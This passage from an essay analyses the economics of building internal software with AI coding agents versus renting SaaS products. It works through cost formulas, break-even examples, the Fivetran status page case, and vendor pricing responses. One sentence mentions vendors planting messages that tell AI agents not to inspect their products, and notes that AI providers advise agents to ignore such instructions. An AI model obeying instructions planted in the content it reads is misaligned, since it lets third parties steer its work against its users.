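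An internal tool can skip much of the work that slows down a public one. It needs no version number, marketing or place in an app store, and its makers know its users by name. In the Stack Overflow developer survey that Malo and colleagues cite, 77 percent of the 13,338 people who build software in-house make small scripts, and 63 percent make tools for their own team. The author of a small script is often its reviewer and only user. Demirer's formula gives a rough idea of the effect of having fewer stages. With two stages after the writing instead of five, the maximum gain from code alone rises from 9.5 to 32 percent. This assumes that the remaining stages resemble those in open-source projects, which nobody has measured.

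Agents are also taking over later stages of development. Autonomous agents raised pull requests by 72 percent but commits by only 34 percent, because they submit pull requests themselves. Among the earliest adopters of Claude Code, the gain in commits held steady for months, then rose sharply when Anthropic released a better model in November 2025. If agents could review code well enough to replace human reviewers, review would no longer limit output.

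An agent could plausibly compare the list in the wholesaler's tracker with last month's deliveries tonight. But suppose one supplier's "delivery date" is the day the goods leave its factory, and only the warehouse manager knows this. The agent would find a mismatch and could not tell which record was right. Demirer expects AI to clear the bottlenecks that don't depend on technical or institutional knowledge, but this one depends on what the warehouse manager knows.

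If checking the tracker, connecting it to the order records and putting it where the sales staff can reach it takes 60 hours of skilled work, which is a guess, that work adds $3,000 or $9,000 at METR's two hourly rates of $50 and $150. The agent-built tracker, which cost $4,200 before testing, then costs $7,200 or $13,200. The freelancer's version, at 150 hours of writing plus the same 60, costs $10,500 or $31,500. The agent's version therefore costs 42 to 69 percent as much as the freelancer's, up from 19 to 56 percent when only the code is counted.

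An agent that halved the 60 hours would save the wholesaler between $1,500 and $4,500, while a free model would save $1,700.

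## Building against buying over a tool's whole life

The agent-built delivery tracker cost the wholesaler $7,200 or $13,200 by the time it was ready for the sales staff, depending on the hourly rate for skilled work. A subscription to a delivery-tracking product would cost far less at first, but the vendor would charge every month. The wholesaler also has to rent a server for its own tracker and pay someone to fix the program when a supplier changes its emails, though these ongoing costs are easier to overlook. To choose sensibly, the wholesaler has to compare the total cost of each option over the same period.

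### What each bill contains

Malo and colleagues write out the two bills for one customer, one workflow and a period of *T* months. Buying costs

Σ*p* + *I* + *A* + *S*

where *p* is the price in one month and Σ means adding up all *T* months. *I* is integration, such as connecting the product to the wholesaler's order records. *A* is administration, which would include setting up accounts for new staff and handling renewals. *S* is the cost of lock-in. If only this vendor's product can read the wholesaler's delivery history, the vendor can raise its price and the wholesaler may have to pay.

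Building costs

*B* + *V* + *M* + Σ(*h* + *m*) + λ*F*

*B* is the cost of implementing the tool, *V* of verifying that it works, and *M* of migrating data and users from whatever came before. Each month adds hosting (*h*) and maintenance (*m*). The last term, λ*F*, is the expected cost of failure, so a one-in-twenty chance of an error that costs $200,000 counts as $10,000. AI charges for writing and testing the code belong in *B* and *V*. Only a tool that calls a language model as it runs, such as a tracker that uses one to read suppliers' emails, adds model charges to *h*.

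Better agents should lower *B*. Malo and colleagues leave open whether they also lower *V*, *m* and *F*.

The building list has no separate integration term, so *B* has to include the work of connecting the tracker to the order records. Only the buying list includes lock-in, although builders become dependent too. Klotz points out that a firm using agents relies on the company that supplies the AI model, but he thinks this binds it less tightly than a software vendor does, because the firm owns the code and can take it to another model. The Next Web's *Is the ‘SaaSpocalypse’ a myth?* describes dependence on the individuals who built the tool, and calls this usually the worse trade. The wholesaler depends on its warehouse manager in this way.

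The set of workflows for which building is a credible alternative to buying is what Malo and colleagues call the software substitution frontier. A workflow lies inside it when

cost of building + Δ < cost of buying

where Δ is the net value of things that are hard to price, such as convenience, control and trust. A positive Δ counts against building. For a finance director who would never trust a home-made payroll program, Δ is large and positive, while for a firm that badly wants control over its tools it is negative. The frontier differs between customers, since one firm may depend on a product that another could easily replace.

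A firm could use Δ to justify almost any decision afterward, unless it puts a price on control or trust beforehand. The researchers propose a test that would partly guard against this by fixing the workflow and the standard of acceptable work before an agent starts, then recording every cost, including people's time. They did not run the test, and they present the two expressions as a list of what it would have to measure.

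### How much of the cost comes later

A common rule of thumb in software engineering is that 60 to 80 percent of a program's lifetime cost comes after initial development, from running, repairing, extending and finally retiring it. Klotz uses this rule to argue against the prediction that cheap code will displace packaged software, because it implies that agents mainly cut the smaller part of the cost. If initial development is 30 percent of the total, for example, cutting that part by 80 percent lowers the total by only 24 percent, and even free development would lower it by only 30 percent.

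The evidence for the rule is old and mixed. For *Characteristics of application software maintenance* (1978), Lientz, Swanson and Tompkins sent a questionnaire to 120 organisations and received 69 replies. In the abstract, 75 to 80 percent is the top of a range of "rough estimates" that prompted the survey. For the survey itself, the abstract reports only that maintenance and enhancement consumed much of programming groups' resources. A follow-up, *Problems in application software maintenance*, covered 487 organisations.

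Koskinen's *Software Maintenance Costs* (2015) lists that larger survey's result as more than half of staff time. Its table of eight studies from 1979 to 2000 gives maintenance shares from just over 50 percent to more than 90. Some studies divide maintenance by the total cost of software, others by the computing department's budget, and others by staff time or effort. These measures can differ a great deal. For example, a department that had stopped writing new programs would spend all its programming time on maintenance, however little each old program needed.

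"Maintenance" also covers more than repairs. McCall, Herndon and Osborne (1985), in *Software Maintenance Management*, a guide for US federal agencies, put maintenance at 60 to 70 percent of each software dollar. They counted enhancements as maintenance, and noted that many people considered most maintenance to be continued development. Glass (2008), in *Frequently Forgotten Fundamental Facts about Software Engineering*, a column first printed in 2001, put maintenance at 60 percent of software costs on average. He attributed about 60 percent of that to enhancements and 17 percent to correcting errors. That makes enhancements about 36 percent of total software costs and error correction about 10 percent. A wholesaler that is happy with its tracker can choose not to pay for new features, but it still has to pay for repairs.

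Shape of Code's *Average maintenance/development cost ratio is less than one* (2017) disputes the rule. Using two sets of data on IBM mainframe software, it estimates that maintenance cost 0.81 times as much as development on average, or about 45 percent of the two combined. Most programs were not used long enough for their maintenance costs to grow large. But a survey of the programs in use on a given day would mostly find long-lived ones, and 79 percent of those cost more to maintain than to write. The estimate assumes that a program costs the same to maintain every year, which the post acknowledges is its weak point.

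The share depends heavily on how long a tool lasts. If a firm drops a tool after 18 months, maintaining it will cost less than the rule suggests, but the firm also has less time to recover what it spent building it.

The old studies measured maintenance by human programmers, and agents can do some of that work. Glass considered most maintenance tasks the same as development tasks, except for understanding the existing program, which took about 30 percent of maintenance time. LSI, a British higher-education institution, argues that in some organisations a change that used to take a programming team a sprint or two (usually about two to four weeks) now takes a few days.

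Klotz expects running costs to fall moderately and development costs to fall much more. People still have to check AI agents' changes, oversee security and decide how the program should adapt. AI also adds costs, such as model fees and quality checks suited to AI-written code. Small tools can take a surprising amount of attention. Brikman describes a start-up that replaced its project tracker with one a colleague had made using AI. By July 2026 it was paying for a commercial product again, because upkeep was taking time from people's real jobs.

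### Two hundred users for three years

Suppose a firm needs a tool for three years and can either buy a product at $25 per user per month or build its own to do the same work. The figures below are illustrative, but the price is realistic. *Selbst bauen statt lizenzieren* (Cornelißen, 2026), written for the trade site KIberblick, gives a list price of almost exactly $25 for the larger plan of Asana, a project-management product.

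Buying adds $30,000 for integration and administration over the three years. Building costs $150,000 to implement, $50,000 to check and migrate, and $40,000 a year to run. These figures exclude lock-in and failures for now.

Each user costs $900 in subscription fees over 36 months, so buying for *n* users costs $900*n* + $30,000. Building costs $150,000 + $50,000 + $120,000 = $320,000, however many people use the tool. The two costs are equal when 900*n* = 290,000, at about 322 users.

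If agents cut the cost of implementation by 80 percent, from $150,000 to $30,000, building costs $200,000 and the break-even point falls to about 189 users. A firm with 200 users should now build, since buying would cost it $210,000. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Case | Cost of building | Cost of buying for 200 users | Break-even number of users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
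| Before agents | $320,000 | $210,000 | 322 |
| Agents cut implementation by 80% | $200,000 | $210,000 | 189 |
| Same, but upkeep is $50,000 a year | $230,000 | $210,000 | 222 |
| Same, but the vendor gives a 20% discount | $200,000 | $174,000 | 236 |
| Same, but upkeep halves to $20,000 a year | $140,000 | $210,000 | 122 |
| Implementation is free, upkeep stays at $40,000 | $170,000 | $210,000 | 156 |

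When agents cut implementation costs by 80 percent, the three-year total falls by only 37.5 percent, and upkeep rises from 37.5 percent of the total to 60 percent. Making implementation free would save another $30,000, while halving upkeep would save $60,000. As code gets cheaper, further cuts in its price matter less and upkeep matters more.

The $10,000 advantage of building is small. It disappears if upkeep comes to $43,333 a year instead of $40,000, if the vendor cuts its price by 6 percent, or if the firm counts the one-in-twenty chance of a $200,000 failure. A vendor with its own coding agents may be able to offer that discount. But a firm that expects to spend $20,000 on leaving the vendor later should add that to the cost of buying, which would triple the advantage.

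The comparison also depends on the choice of three years. For 200 users, building costs $50,000 more than buying at the start and then saves about $1,667 a month, so it takes 30 months to break even. Before agents, it would have taken eight and a half years. If the firm reorganises after two years and no longer needs the tool, building will have cost $160,000, compared with $150,000 for buying. If it keeps the tool for five years, building costs $50,000 less than buying.

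### A replacement for a $65,000 product

Fivetran, which sells software that moves companies' data between systems, has published a rare account of what such a project cost. Its status page tells customers which of its services are working. Fivetran rented the page from Atlassian for about $65,000 a year, largely because Atlassian charged for each of the roughly 26,000 people signed up for notifications. Two engineers using coding agents built a replacement in about four months. Fivetran's *We built our own status page with AI* (2026) reports about 1,050 hours of work. At an assumed $100 an hour, plus at most $4,500 for AI tokens, the replacement cost about $109,500 to build.

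The engineers spent 52 hours on requirements and design, 88 on preparing specifications for the agents and 160 on setting up the agents themselves. The first version took 162 hours, or 16 percent of the total. Getting it ready for customers took 587 hours, or 56 percent. The prototype had only simulated its log-in system, so the engineers had to connect a real one. They moved 26,000 subscribers without losing any or notifying them twice, which took 40 hours of scripting before they corrected the data. They tested how the system would handle mass notifications, and fixed errors such as old incidents missing from the uptime record. The first version was ready at the end of April, and the page went live in late July.

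Even if the agents had produced that first version with no human effort, the project would have taken nearly 890 hours. Fivetran's split resembles the example above, where checking and migration account for $50,000 of the $80,000 the firm spends before launch once it has agents.

Fivetran forecasts that running the page will cost between $12,400 and $25,000 a year, including $2,400 to $4,800 for infrastructure and about $10,000 for a tenth of an engineer's time. At its rate of $100 an hour, a tenth of a 2,000-hour working year would cost $20,000, which probably explains the upper figure. The company puts its savings at $40,000 to $53,000 a year and its payback period at about two and a half years. These estimates leave out at least $10,000 a year of engineers' time spent on the old page. Including it would shorten the payback period to between 1.7 and 2.2 years.

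The team estimated the hours for its tasks rather than logging them, and the estimates leave out untracked management, quality assurance and design work. Cornelißen notes that the total could also be too high if the engineers did other work while the agents ran.

Fivetran says it spent 300 hours on one-off preparation that will help with its next project. But 140 of those hours went on requirements and specifications for this status page, so only the 160 spent on the agents would clearly be useful again, saving about $16,000 next time.

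The company ranked control over reliability above pricing as a reason to build, because a status page has to stay up when other systems fail and the company's engineers could not fix the slow parts of Atlassian's product. In the notation of Malo and colleagues, the company's Δ was negative.

Fivetran says it would probably have kept the subscription if the bill had been $10,000 a year instead of $65,000. At that price, the subscription would have cost less than the lowest forecast for running the replacement.

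Many subscriptions are that size. For 50 users, Cornelißen found list prices of €5,400 to €11,700 a year for plans from Monday.com and Notion, and up to $14,994 for Asana. If a home-made Asana cost as much to build as Fivetran's page, and ran at the lowest cost that Fivetran forecasts, it would save $2,594 a year and take 42 years to pay for itself. Cornelißen reports that the hosts of a German technology podcast disagree about such tools. Philipp Glöckler hears of firms building their own copies of Notion or Asana, and compares a few hundred euros of running costs with a five-figure licence. Philipp Klöckner replies that a firm can now build something like Monday.com for less than its maker once spent, but not for less than a licence costs.

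Brandur Leach reaches a similar result for a smaller bill in *The Minimum Viable Unit of Saleable Software*. A LinkedIn user had boasted of replacing Jira, Atlassian's task tracker, which cost his company $400 a month. Leach prices an engineer at $96 an hour and generously assumes that the replacement takes two weeks to build and two hours a month to maintain. It would then pay for itself after 37 months, or never if upkeep took more than about four hours a month. Leach recommends switching to a cheaper vendor, an option left out when a firm compares only its current product with a home-built tool.

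Leach's other example is Salesforce, at about $500 per user per month for a full package, a price he got from Google's AI model Gemini. Fifty users would cost $25,000 a month, enough to pay for one and a half engineers working full time on a replacement. Leach thinks that comes closer to a case for building. He sells software, so he has an interest in the answer, but readers can check his arithmetic.

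### Small parts of products, and tools nobody sells

With 80 employees, the wholesaler could never reach 189 users. If everyone there used the $25 product for three years, it would pay $102,000, against $200,000 for building the equivalent with agents. But, as with the logistics package, it may need only a tenth of the product. Malo and colleagues give the example of an organisation that rents a professional image editor and uses it only to crop pictures, remove backgrounds and export files. If every cost of building also shrinks to a tenth, building costs $20,000, about a fifth of the cost of buying.

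Some costs will not shrink like that, because even a small tool that people share needs a log-in, a server, backups and someone responsible for it. If these costs make up half of the $200,000 and only the other half shrinks to a tenth, building costs $110,000 and the wholesaler should buy after all. Fivetran's status page was a small application, and most of the work on it went into things that customers never see.

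Firms that already have those parts are in a much better position. *Can we replace a $150k Looker with a bucket of HTML files?* (Lequin, 2026) describes a company of about 500 people that pays for Looker, a product for making charts and dashboards from company data. In February a colleague on Lequin's three-person data platform team used AI to build a small service that stores dashboards Claude has written as web pages, so that anyone in the company can open them. It took an afternoon, because the company already ran its own servers and log-in system. When the team later let the pages query the company's database, it did not have to write access rules, because the database already had them.

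Eight months after the first version, the service had about as many weekly users as Looker, whose use had fallen by a third. The saving on Looker licences may be less than a third, though. Lequin assumes an average licence of $150,000 a year for about 300 users. If Looker charged by user, a third fewer users would save $50,000 a year, but anyone who still needs even one Looker function has to keep an account.

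The team's costs also went beyond that afternoon. For months, any dashboard could run code with the access rights of whoever opened it and could have copied data out in that person's name. The team knowingly accepted this risk, partly because the service was internal and partly because, in Lequin's words, "nothing else did this job". It later redesigned the service, mainly to fix the security. In the cost expression, the team accepted a large λ*F* to keep *B* and *V* small.

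As Lequin's last reason suggests, a firm can't compare building with buying if no vendor sells the tool. Its alternative is a spreadsheet, a lot of phone calls or doing without, so it has to compare the cost of building with the cost of leaving the problem unsolved. Even Brikman thinks AI-built software makes perfect sense where no product exists.

Suppose 15 of the wholesaler's sales staff each spend ten minutes a day calling the warehouse about late orders. That comes to 625 hours a year, or $56,250 over three years at $30 an hour. If the tracker stops half the calls, it saves $28,125. With two hours of upkeep a month, the tracker costs $10,800 over the three years if skilled work costs $50 an hour and $24,000 if it costs $150, excluding a small hosting bill. It is worth building at either rate, provided the staff use the saved time productively.

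If a vendor did sell a suitable product at $25 per user, the fees for those 15 people would come to $13,500. The wholesaler should then build if it can find someone to do the work for $50 an hour. If it has to pay $150, it should buy, unless connecting the product to its order records turns out to be expensive.

For very small tools, whether building is worthwhile depends almost entirely on upkeep. Steve Newman's spam page took less than an hour to make and would save him nearly eight hours over three years. If repairs took more than about two and a quarter hours a year, clicking through Gmail would take him less time overall.

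## Which software is exposed and how vendors respond

The comparisons so far considered one product at a time and treated its price as fixed. A large company uses hundreds of products and won't estimate hosting, upkeep and failure costs for each, so it needs a rule for deciding which ones to examine. Its vendors can also change their prices and products in response.

### Two theories of what a firm should own

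Academic advice on whether to build or buy draws mostly on two theories. The first, transaction cost economics, which Coase began and Williamson developed, concerns the costs of dealing with a supplier beyond the price, such as agreeing a contract, checking the work and settling disputes. In Klotz's summary, Williamson named three features of a deal that determine how the firm should organise it: how specific the investment is to that deal ("asset specificity"), how hard it is to specify and monitor the supplier's work, and how often the deal recurs.

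Suppose the wholesaler pays a contractor to write its delivery tracker around the email formats of its forty suppliers. No other company wants the tracker, and the contractor understands it best. When a supplier changes its email format, the contractor can charge far more for the repair than the work costs, up to the price of replacing the tracker. Economists call this hold-up, and a firm can avoid it by employing the programmer itself.

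Klotz argues that cheap code favours building specialised software, because it lowers the cost of making it. But cheap code also makes it safer to hire outsiders to write specialised tools, because it reduces the danger of hold-up. If an agent-built replacement costs $7,200 or $13,200, as estimated earlier, the contractor can't demand much more than that for a repair.

Jay Barney argued in 1991, in a statement of the resource-based view, that a firm keeps an advantage over its competitors only through resources that are valuable, rare, hard to imitate and hard to substitute. By this reasoning a firm should own software that gives it such an advantage, even when renting would cost less. The wholesaler's rules for approving returns may be unlike any other company's, which under transaction cost economics is a reason to build a tool for them. But the resource-based view gives no such reason,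 because customers don't choose a wholesaler for its internal paperwork.

Klotz cites a 2009 review of 191 articles on IT outsourcing that gives both theories some support. Specificity, strategic importance and uncertainty in the firm's environment were the most consistent predictors of how firms organised the work. Firms that outsourced mainly to save money were less satisfied than those that did so for strategic reasons. All of this research predates coding agents.

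### Seven factors and four types of application

From the two theories and the practical literature on IT spending, Klotz draws seven factors in the build-or-buy decision. He then works out how AI changes each one, for the firm that builds and for the vendor:

| Factor | Building with agents | Buying | Where Klotz sees the balance moving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole-life cost | Much cheaper development, somewhat cheaper upkeep, new bills for AI and checking | Vendors still share costs among customers | To building for simple applications, hardly at all for systems of record |
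| Setting the firm apart | More ideas become affordable | AI features let customers adapt products further | To building where the firm's own logic or data matters |
| Fit with the firm's processes | Cheap tailoring, if someone can state the requirements | Tailoring within the product's limits | To building for moderately or highly specific needs |
| Dependence on suppliers | The firm owns its code but relies on an AI provider | AI features make leaving harder | Moderately to building |
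| Speed | Days or weeks for a well-defined tool, longer if it must connect to others | Years of accumulated features | To building for new kinds of application |
| Quality and compliance | Subtle errors, immature audit records | Certificates and a track record | Strongly to buying in regulated work |
| The firm's own skills | Staff must direct agents and check their output | Few technical skills needed | To buying for firms below a minimum level |

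According to Klotz, a firm without people who can direct agents and check the results should not build, however favourable the other six factors are. Under that rule, the wholesaler, which employs no programmers, would need outside help before starting on the tracker.

He then sorts applications into four types by their complexity, how specific they are to one firm and how heavily the law regulates them. Commodity utilities, such as a basic reporting dashboard, are simple, generic and lightly regulated, and he advises firms to build them by default. He also considers differentiating custom applications, such as a firm's own analytics or a feature its customers use, good candidates for building. He advises firms to keep buying regulated standard applications, such as health records and financial reporting, and mission-critical systems of record, such as a bank's core accounts, though they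 might build extensions around the systems of record.

Regulation is a major reason the last two groups stay with vendors. European rules such as DORA, for financial firms, and the Medical Device Regulation require certification and documentation that established vendors have spent years assembling. Klotz adds that when software built in-house fails, the firm bears the full loss, and its officers may be liable if the failure breaks the law. Companies that sell AI coding tools disclaim responsibility for the code. Buying software doesn't remove all of this risk, since an employer still owes the tax if its payroll program miscalculates it. But the vendor has an audit record, and thousands of other customers would probably have noticed the fault.

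Cheap code also weakens the reason for building applications that set a firm apart from its competitors. If the wholesaler wins customers because its tracker gives reliable delivery dates, a rival can have an agent build a similar one, and neither firm then has an advantage. Klotz calls this the rarity paradox and expects the advantage to move from the application to the firm's skill at building with AI, including its collected prompts and its routines for checking code.

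That skill may not stay rare for long. Klotz says that what AI systems can do often changes every quarter, so some of the experience will soon be out of date. Rivals would find it harder to copy the wholesaler's knowledge of its suppliers, such as which ones use "delivery date" to mean the day the goods leave the factory. A tracker that saves phone calls is worth having even if every rival has one.

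### How well the types fit

Klotz derived his framework from theory and from a judgement of what agents could do in early 2026, and he has not tested it on firms. He concedes that weighting the same factors differently could lead to different recommendations.

Klotz's advice on commodity utilities is the hardest to reconcile with transaction cost economics, which implies that firms should buy generic software. He also finds that the speed argument for building is weakest in commoditised categories with mature vendors. The advice makes more sense for his examples, such as dashboards, which have to match the firm's own data and so are less generic than the label suggests.

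Some evidence on firms' plans fits this pattern. *Agent Supplier or Featureware* (2026), by the market research firm IDC, reports that the chief information officers IDC spoke with are not considering writing core accounting or HR systems, but might build auxiliary applications for planning, managing pay or logistics. IDC sees a gradual move toward building software where customers' requirements vary widely and legal complexity is low. The officers were describing intentions, and IDC was writing for software vendors.

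Open-source projects also hint at which products are exposed. Malo and colleagues searched for open-source alternatives to 12 commercial products. All six candidate alternatives to Screen Studio, a screen recorder, had appeared since coding agents arrived in February 2025, as had four of the five for Smallpdf, a PDF editor. Both are narrow products whose output a customer can easily check. QuillBot, a paraphrasing tool, attracted no new candidates, perhaps because people can ask a general AI assistant to paraphrase instead. The numbers are small and count projects rather than lost customers.

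Klotz's three dimensions leave out data. A legal search page may be simple to build, but a customer that copied it would lack the documents it searches. INSEAD Knowledge, the business school's magazine, names LexisNexis, Thomson Reuters and Nielsen as owners of data that general AI models can't access.

The research firm Forrester thinks far more is at risk. According to its report *AppGen Is An Existential Threat To The Enterprise App Business*, vendors' remaining protection was the industry knowledge built into their products, and language models now supply that knowledge to anyone building software. Forrester quotes the chief information officer of a North American energy company that has frozen all new application purchases and starts by developing on a low-code platform, a tool for assembling programs with little hand-written code. Even so, Forrester exempts functions with high legal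 risk, such as the general ledger. Every competitor can also get the knowledge in a model, and the wholesaler's agent would not learn about the factory dates from it.

The same product can belong to different types in different firms. Thoughtworks, a consultancy that develops software for clients, argues that customer records used to be a utility but can now be strategic, because a firm can use AI to get more out of them. It thinks start-ups and mid-sized companies can reasonably build their own customer systems, but that large enterprises are different. Thoughtworks has an interest in selling custom software, though it also stopped using three rented tools in its own marketing department.

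### What a threat to build is worth

A firm that never builds its own software can still benefit from cheap code when it negotiates with a vendor. Suppose a firm with 200 users is renewing a subscription for three years. It has already connected the product to its other systems, so staying costs the subscription fees plus, say, $10,000 for administration. Its reservation price is the highest fee at which staying is no worse than its best alternative.

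One alternative is a rival product at $25 per user per month. That would cost $180,000 in fees, $30,000 for integration and administration and perhaps $50,000 to move data and retrain staff, or $260,000 in all. The 200 users make 7,200 monthly payments over three years, so the firm should accept any renewal price *p* for which

7,200*p* + $10,000 ≤ $260,000

which gives a reservation price of $34.72. Building would have cost $320,000 before agents, by the earlier estimate, so it had no effect on the negotiation. With agents it costs $200,000, and the reservation price falls to $26.39. A vendor that had planned to ask for $34 now has to offer about $26 to keep the customer. The firm saves $57,600 over three years without writing any software.

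The vendor can usually afford the discount because an extra user of ordinary software costs it little, but it has to believe that the firm would otherwise build its own. If it thinks the firm would pay $40,000 to avoid responsibility for its own software, it can hold out for $31.94. With 80 users, the wholesaler can't make a credible threat, because building the same full product would cost it less than renewing only if the vendor asked for more than $65.97.

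The finance chief who writes the anonymous newsletter OnlyCFO has tried threatening to "vibecode" a replacement for a vendor's software, and reports that the threat alone is often enough to get a "special deal". The writer advises starting at least four months before renewal so that the vendor has time to worry. In OnlyCFO's *It's a Buyer's Market* (2026), the writer says the AI threat has made buyers "scarily powerful". This is one buyer's experience, and vendors rarely publish their private concessions.

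Klotz expects vendors to put their savings from agents into new features instead of cutting prices. A former software founder interviewed by CFO Brew (2026) expects lower prices to be the biggest effect, with small specialised products hit harder than integrated platforms. Both could be right if vendors keep their list prices but give discounts to customers who bargain. The wholesaler would then pay more than larger customers for the same product.

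CFO Brew also describes how two CNBC reporters with no coding experience copied a Monday.com dashboard in under an hour. Such a demo costs a buyer almost nothing, but a vendor has reason to discount it, because the first version of Fivetran's status page took only 16 percent of the project's hours. Rival vendors also remain a serious threat. According to *The Hidden Moat* (2026), a report by the analyst firm Futurum, customers who leave a SaaS product in most categories are more likely to switch to another one than to replace it with AI.

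### How vendors change their products

Vendors are using coding agents too. Klotz expects them to release features faster, build AI into their products and give customers more room to customize them. For example, an assistant inside the wholesaler's sales application might add a column or set up an approval step when someone asks for it. This makes a packaged product more like a custom one, but not equivalent, because a SaaS vendor runs one program for all its customers and can't let each of them redesign the underlying data and processes.

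Many customers seem to like having the vendor do this work. In IDC's April 2026 survey of organisations with at least 500 employees, agents that vendors package inside applications and agents that customers configure in a vendor's visual builder grew fastest in number, while agents that firms assembled themselves grew slowest. The survey counted agents, not spending, and IDC still sees heavy demand for custom agents in processes unique to one firm.

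Some vendors may also try to make their products harder to copy. Malo and colleagues list withholding technical guides, publishing only video tutorials and displaying a message that tells agents not to inspect the product. They found no evidence that any of these tactics work. An agent can operate a product through its screen, models can process video, and AI providers advise their agents not to follow instructions they come across in a product. Withholding guides also makes the product harder for customers to use.

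### Custom screens over a rented core

A firm can also rent part of an application and build the rest. Chad Fowler, a software engineer, argues for this in *SaaS Isn't Dead. Sameness Is* (2026), a post on his blog, The Phoenix Architecture. He borrows Stewart Brand's idea of pace layers, the parts of a complex system that change at different speeds. In business software, the slow layers include authoritative data, permissions, audit history and tax rules, while screens, reports and approval steps change quickly. Fowler would have companies share or rent the slow layers and generate the fast ones.

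The wholesaler could keep its order records in a purchased system and have an agent write the late-deliveries page on top of that system. If the page breaks, staff can go back to phoning the warehouse and the orders are safe, whereas the wholesaler might not know what it had sold if a home-made order system corrupted its data.

Fowler illustrates the benefit with fifty employees who each lose twenty minutes a day to a workflow that fits them badly. That is about 4,200 hours over 250 working days, or $125,000 a year at $30 an hour. Fowler thinks such a loss may not justify six months of custom development but could easily justify a few days.

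Companies have tried tailoring packaged products before, with poor results. Whenever the vendor released a new version, someone had to reconcile it with the customer's changes. After several years, the customer was stuck on an old version full of changes that nobody fully understood. Vendors therefore told customers to configure products rather than customise them. Fowler instead proposes keeping a record of what the customer wants, the rules that apply and the tests the software must pass, and regenerating the code whenever something changes. He admits that this rests on a large assumption. If the record is incomplete or out of date, the new code will be wrong in the same way.

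Fowler also wants to keep the benefits of uniform software. New employees may already know Salesforce, consultants can set it up, and thousands of customers find its bugs. If each of a vendor's customers runs a different generated application, someone has to support and test them all, and a security certificate for one may mean little for another. He proposes that the vendor control log-ins, permissions and monitoring for every version, much as cloud providers do for the programs they host. He offers no example of a vendor that does this at scale.

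Several advisers recommend a similar division between bought and custom-built software. Futurum calls extending purchased systems the strongest use of AI-built tools. Deloitte calls a custom layer over a rented system of record an "agentic overlay", and warns that a firm may build something its vendor is about to release. Klotz also expects firms to replace modules of an application more often than whole platforms.

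### The $234 billion estimate

Customers who put their own screens or agents on top of a rented system may need fewer user accounts. The research firm Gartner (2026) estimated in July that this kind of change puts at risk up to $234 billion of spending on enterprise applications between then and 2030. In what Gartner calls "agentic arbitrage", AI agents complete tasks across several systems, so people open the individual applications less often.

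Suppose an agent updates the wholesaler's customer records from emails and calls, and 12 of the 15 sales staff no longer open the sales application. If the wholesaler cancels their $50-a-month subscriptions, the vendor loses $7,200 a year. The wholesaler may have bought the agent from another vendor, but it still depends on the sales application to hold the records.

Gartner's figure is therefore a poor measure of how much software firms will build for themselves. Gartner's *SaaSpocalypse* (2026), the page for a March webinar that already used the figure, describes value shifting to "AI-native systems". George Brocklehurst, the Gartner analyst behind it, expects transformation more than collapse. Channel Dive reports that he expects software spending to grow by roughly 12 percent through 2030, and that most businesses don't plan to replace their main sales or planning systems with ones they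 build themselves.

The number is also hard to interpret. "Up to" makes it a ceiling, and "exposed" spending may never leave the vendor. Gartner's release gives no method. It says the exposed amount will be roughly 20 percent of enterprise application SaaS spending by 2030, which implies total spending of about $1.17 trillion. That could be the total for all the years to 2030 or for 2030 alone, and the annual market would be several times larger if it is for 2030 alone. The estimate also depends on capable agents, and Brocklehurst told Channel Dive that about 70 percent of those on sale are "agent-washing".

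The mechanism affects even the types of product that Klotz considers safe. A firm can keep its system of record for decades and still cancel most of the accounts on it.

Vendors are responding by moving away from per-user pricing. Fowler suggests that a payroll provider could charge for each employee it pays or each tax filing it completes. AI features give vendors another reason to change. Each use costs the vendor money, so heavy users on a flat subscription reduce its margin, as *The Headless Firm* (2026) points out. These costs also limit the discounts a vendor can offer at renewal. In June, GitHub replaced its flat price for premium requests with per-token charges, and Zendesk and Workday have also changed their pricing, according to CIO Dive.

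Usage pricing can cost customers more later. The research firm Forrester warns in *2026 H1 Enterprise Software Earnings Reveal A New Vendor Power Play* that vendors treat this year's usage as the starting point for next year's contract, so usage from an unmonitored trial can become a minimum commitment. It advises customers to negotiate spending limits and unit prices while their usage is still small.

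Forrester also expects workflows to replace data as the main thing that ties customers to a vendor. A firm can export its records but not the rules, permissions and agent behaviour it has set up inside the product. In the renewal example, if recreating those added $60,000 to the cost of building, the firm's reservation price would rise from $26.39 to $34.72, and the vendor could ask for $34 again.

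## Finding and defining the problem a tool should solve

The wholesaler could compare building a tool with buying one only because its warehouse manager had already worked out that a list of late orders would stop the phone calls. Many firms never work out what a tool should do, and cheap code doesn't help with a task that nobody has thought of automating.

Evans based his September 2026 argument on the observation that most people aren't tool builders and don't instinctively ask how else they could do their jobs. A great divorce lawyer spends the day thinking about cases and clients, not about ideal legal software. People may therefore keep doing a task without noticing that a program could remove it. Microsoft has long offered Excel users templates as hints of what they could make, yet Evans says someone still built a company around every one of those templates.

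He then argues that most of what firms automated in recent decades wasn't obvious to tool builders either. The problem was often hidden inside another one, and solving it meant redefining it. Many software companies succeeded after half a dozen attempts by others had failed because they took the wrong approach or tackled the wrong problem.

Given that history, cheap code also matters more than Evans suggests. If six attempts fail for each one that works, cutting the cost of an attempt from $150,000 to $30,000, as in the earlier example, saves $720,000 on the failures alone. But someone still has to think of each attempt and persuade people to try it.

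Suppose the wholesaler's forty suppliers send 600 invoices a month, and a clerk in accounts compares each one with the order and the delivery note, asks someone to approve it and pays it. The 480 that match take five minutes each. The other 120 take half an hour each because, for example, 96 valves arrived instead of 100 or the supplier added a freight charge. That makes 40 hours a month on matching invoices and 60 on exceptions.

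A wholesaler's clerk might ask for a program that reads invoices and fills in the payment form. An outsider might ask why the wholesaler waits for invoices, since it knows what it ordered, what price it agreed to and what arrived. The wholesaler could pay on that basis, as some manufacturers do, and the invoice-reading program would then be unnecessary.

An experiment with 515 high-growth start-ups supports Evans's point about how much firms overlook. Kim, Kim and Koning (2026), in *Mapping AI into Production*, told some of the firms how others had reorganised production around AI, and those firms found 44 percent more uses for it than the rest. Start-ups of this kind presumably employ plenty of tool builders, yet they had missed uses that a few examples helped them find. The result also suggests that showing people what similar firms have done can help them find uses without a gift for invention.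 But the experiment counted uses of AI, and custom tools may not contain any AI, so the result may not carry over to them.

### Improvised and institutionalised work

Evans places a company's software on a spectrum. At one end are dedicated systems for institutionalised work, such as SAP's accounting software. The vendor and the customer have spent a long time settling the correct way to do each task, and everyone has to do it that way. At the other end are the spreadsheets, email and shared folders that staff use to improvise when the dedicated systems make it difficult or impossible to handle exceptions and one-off questions.

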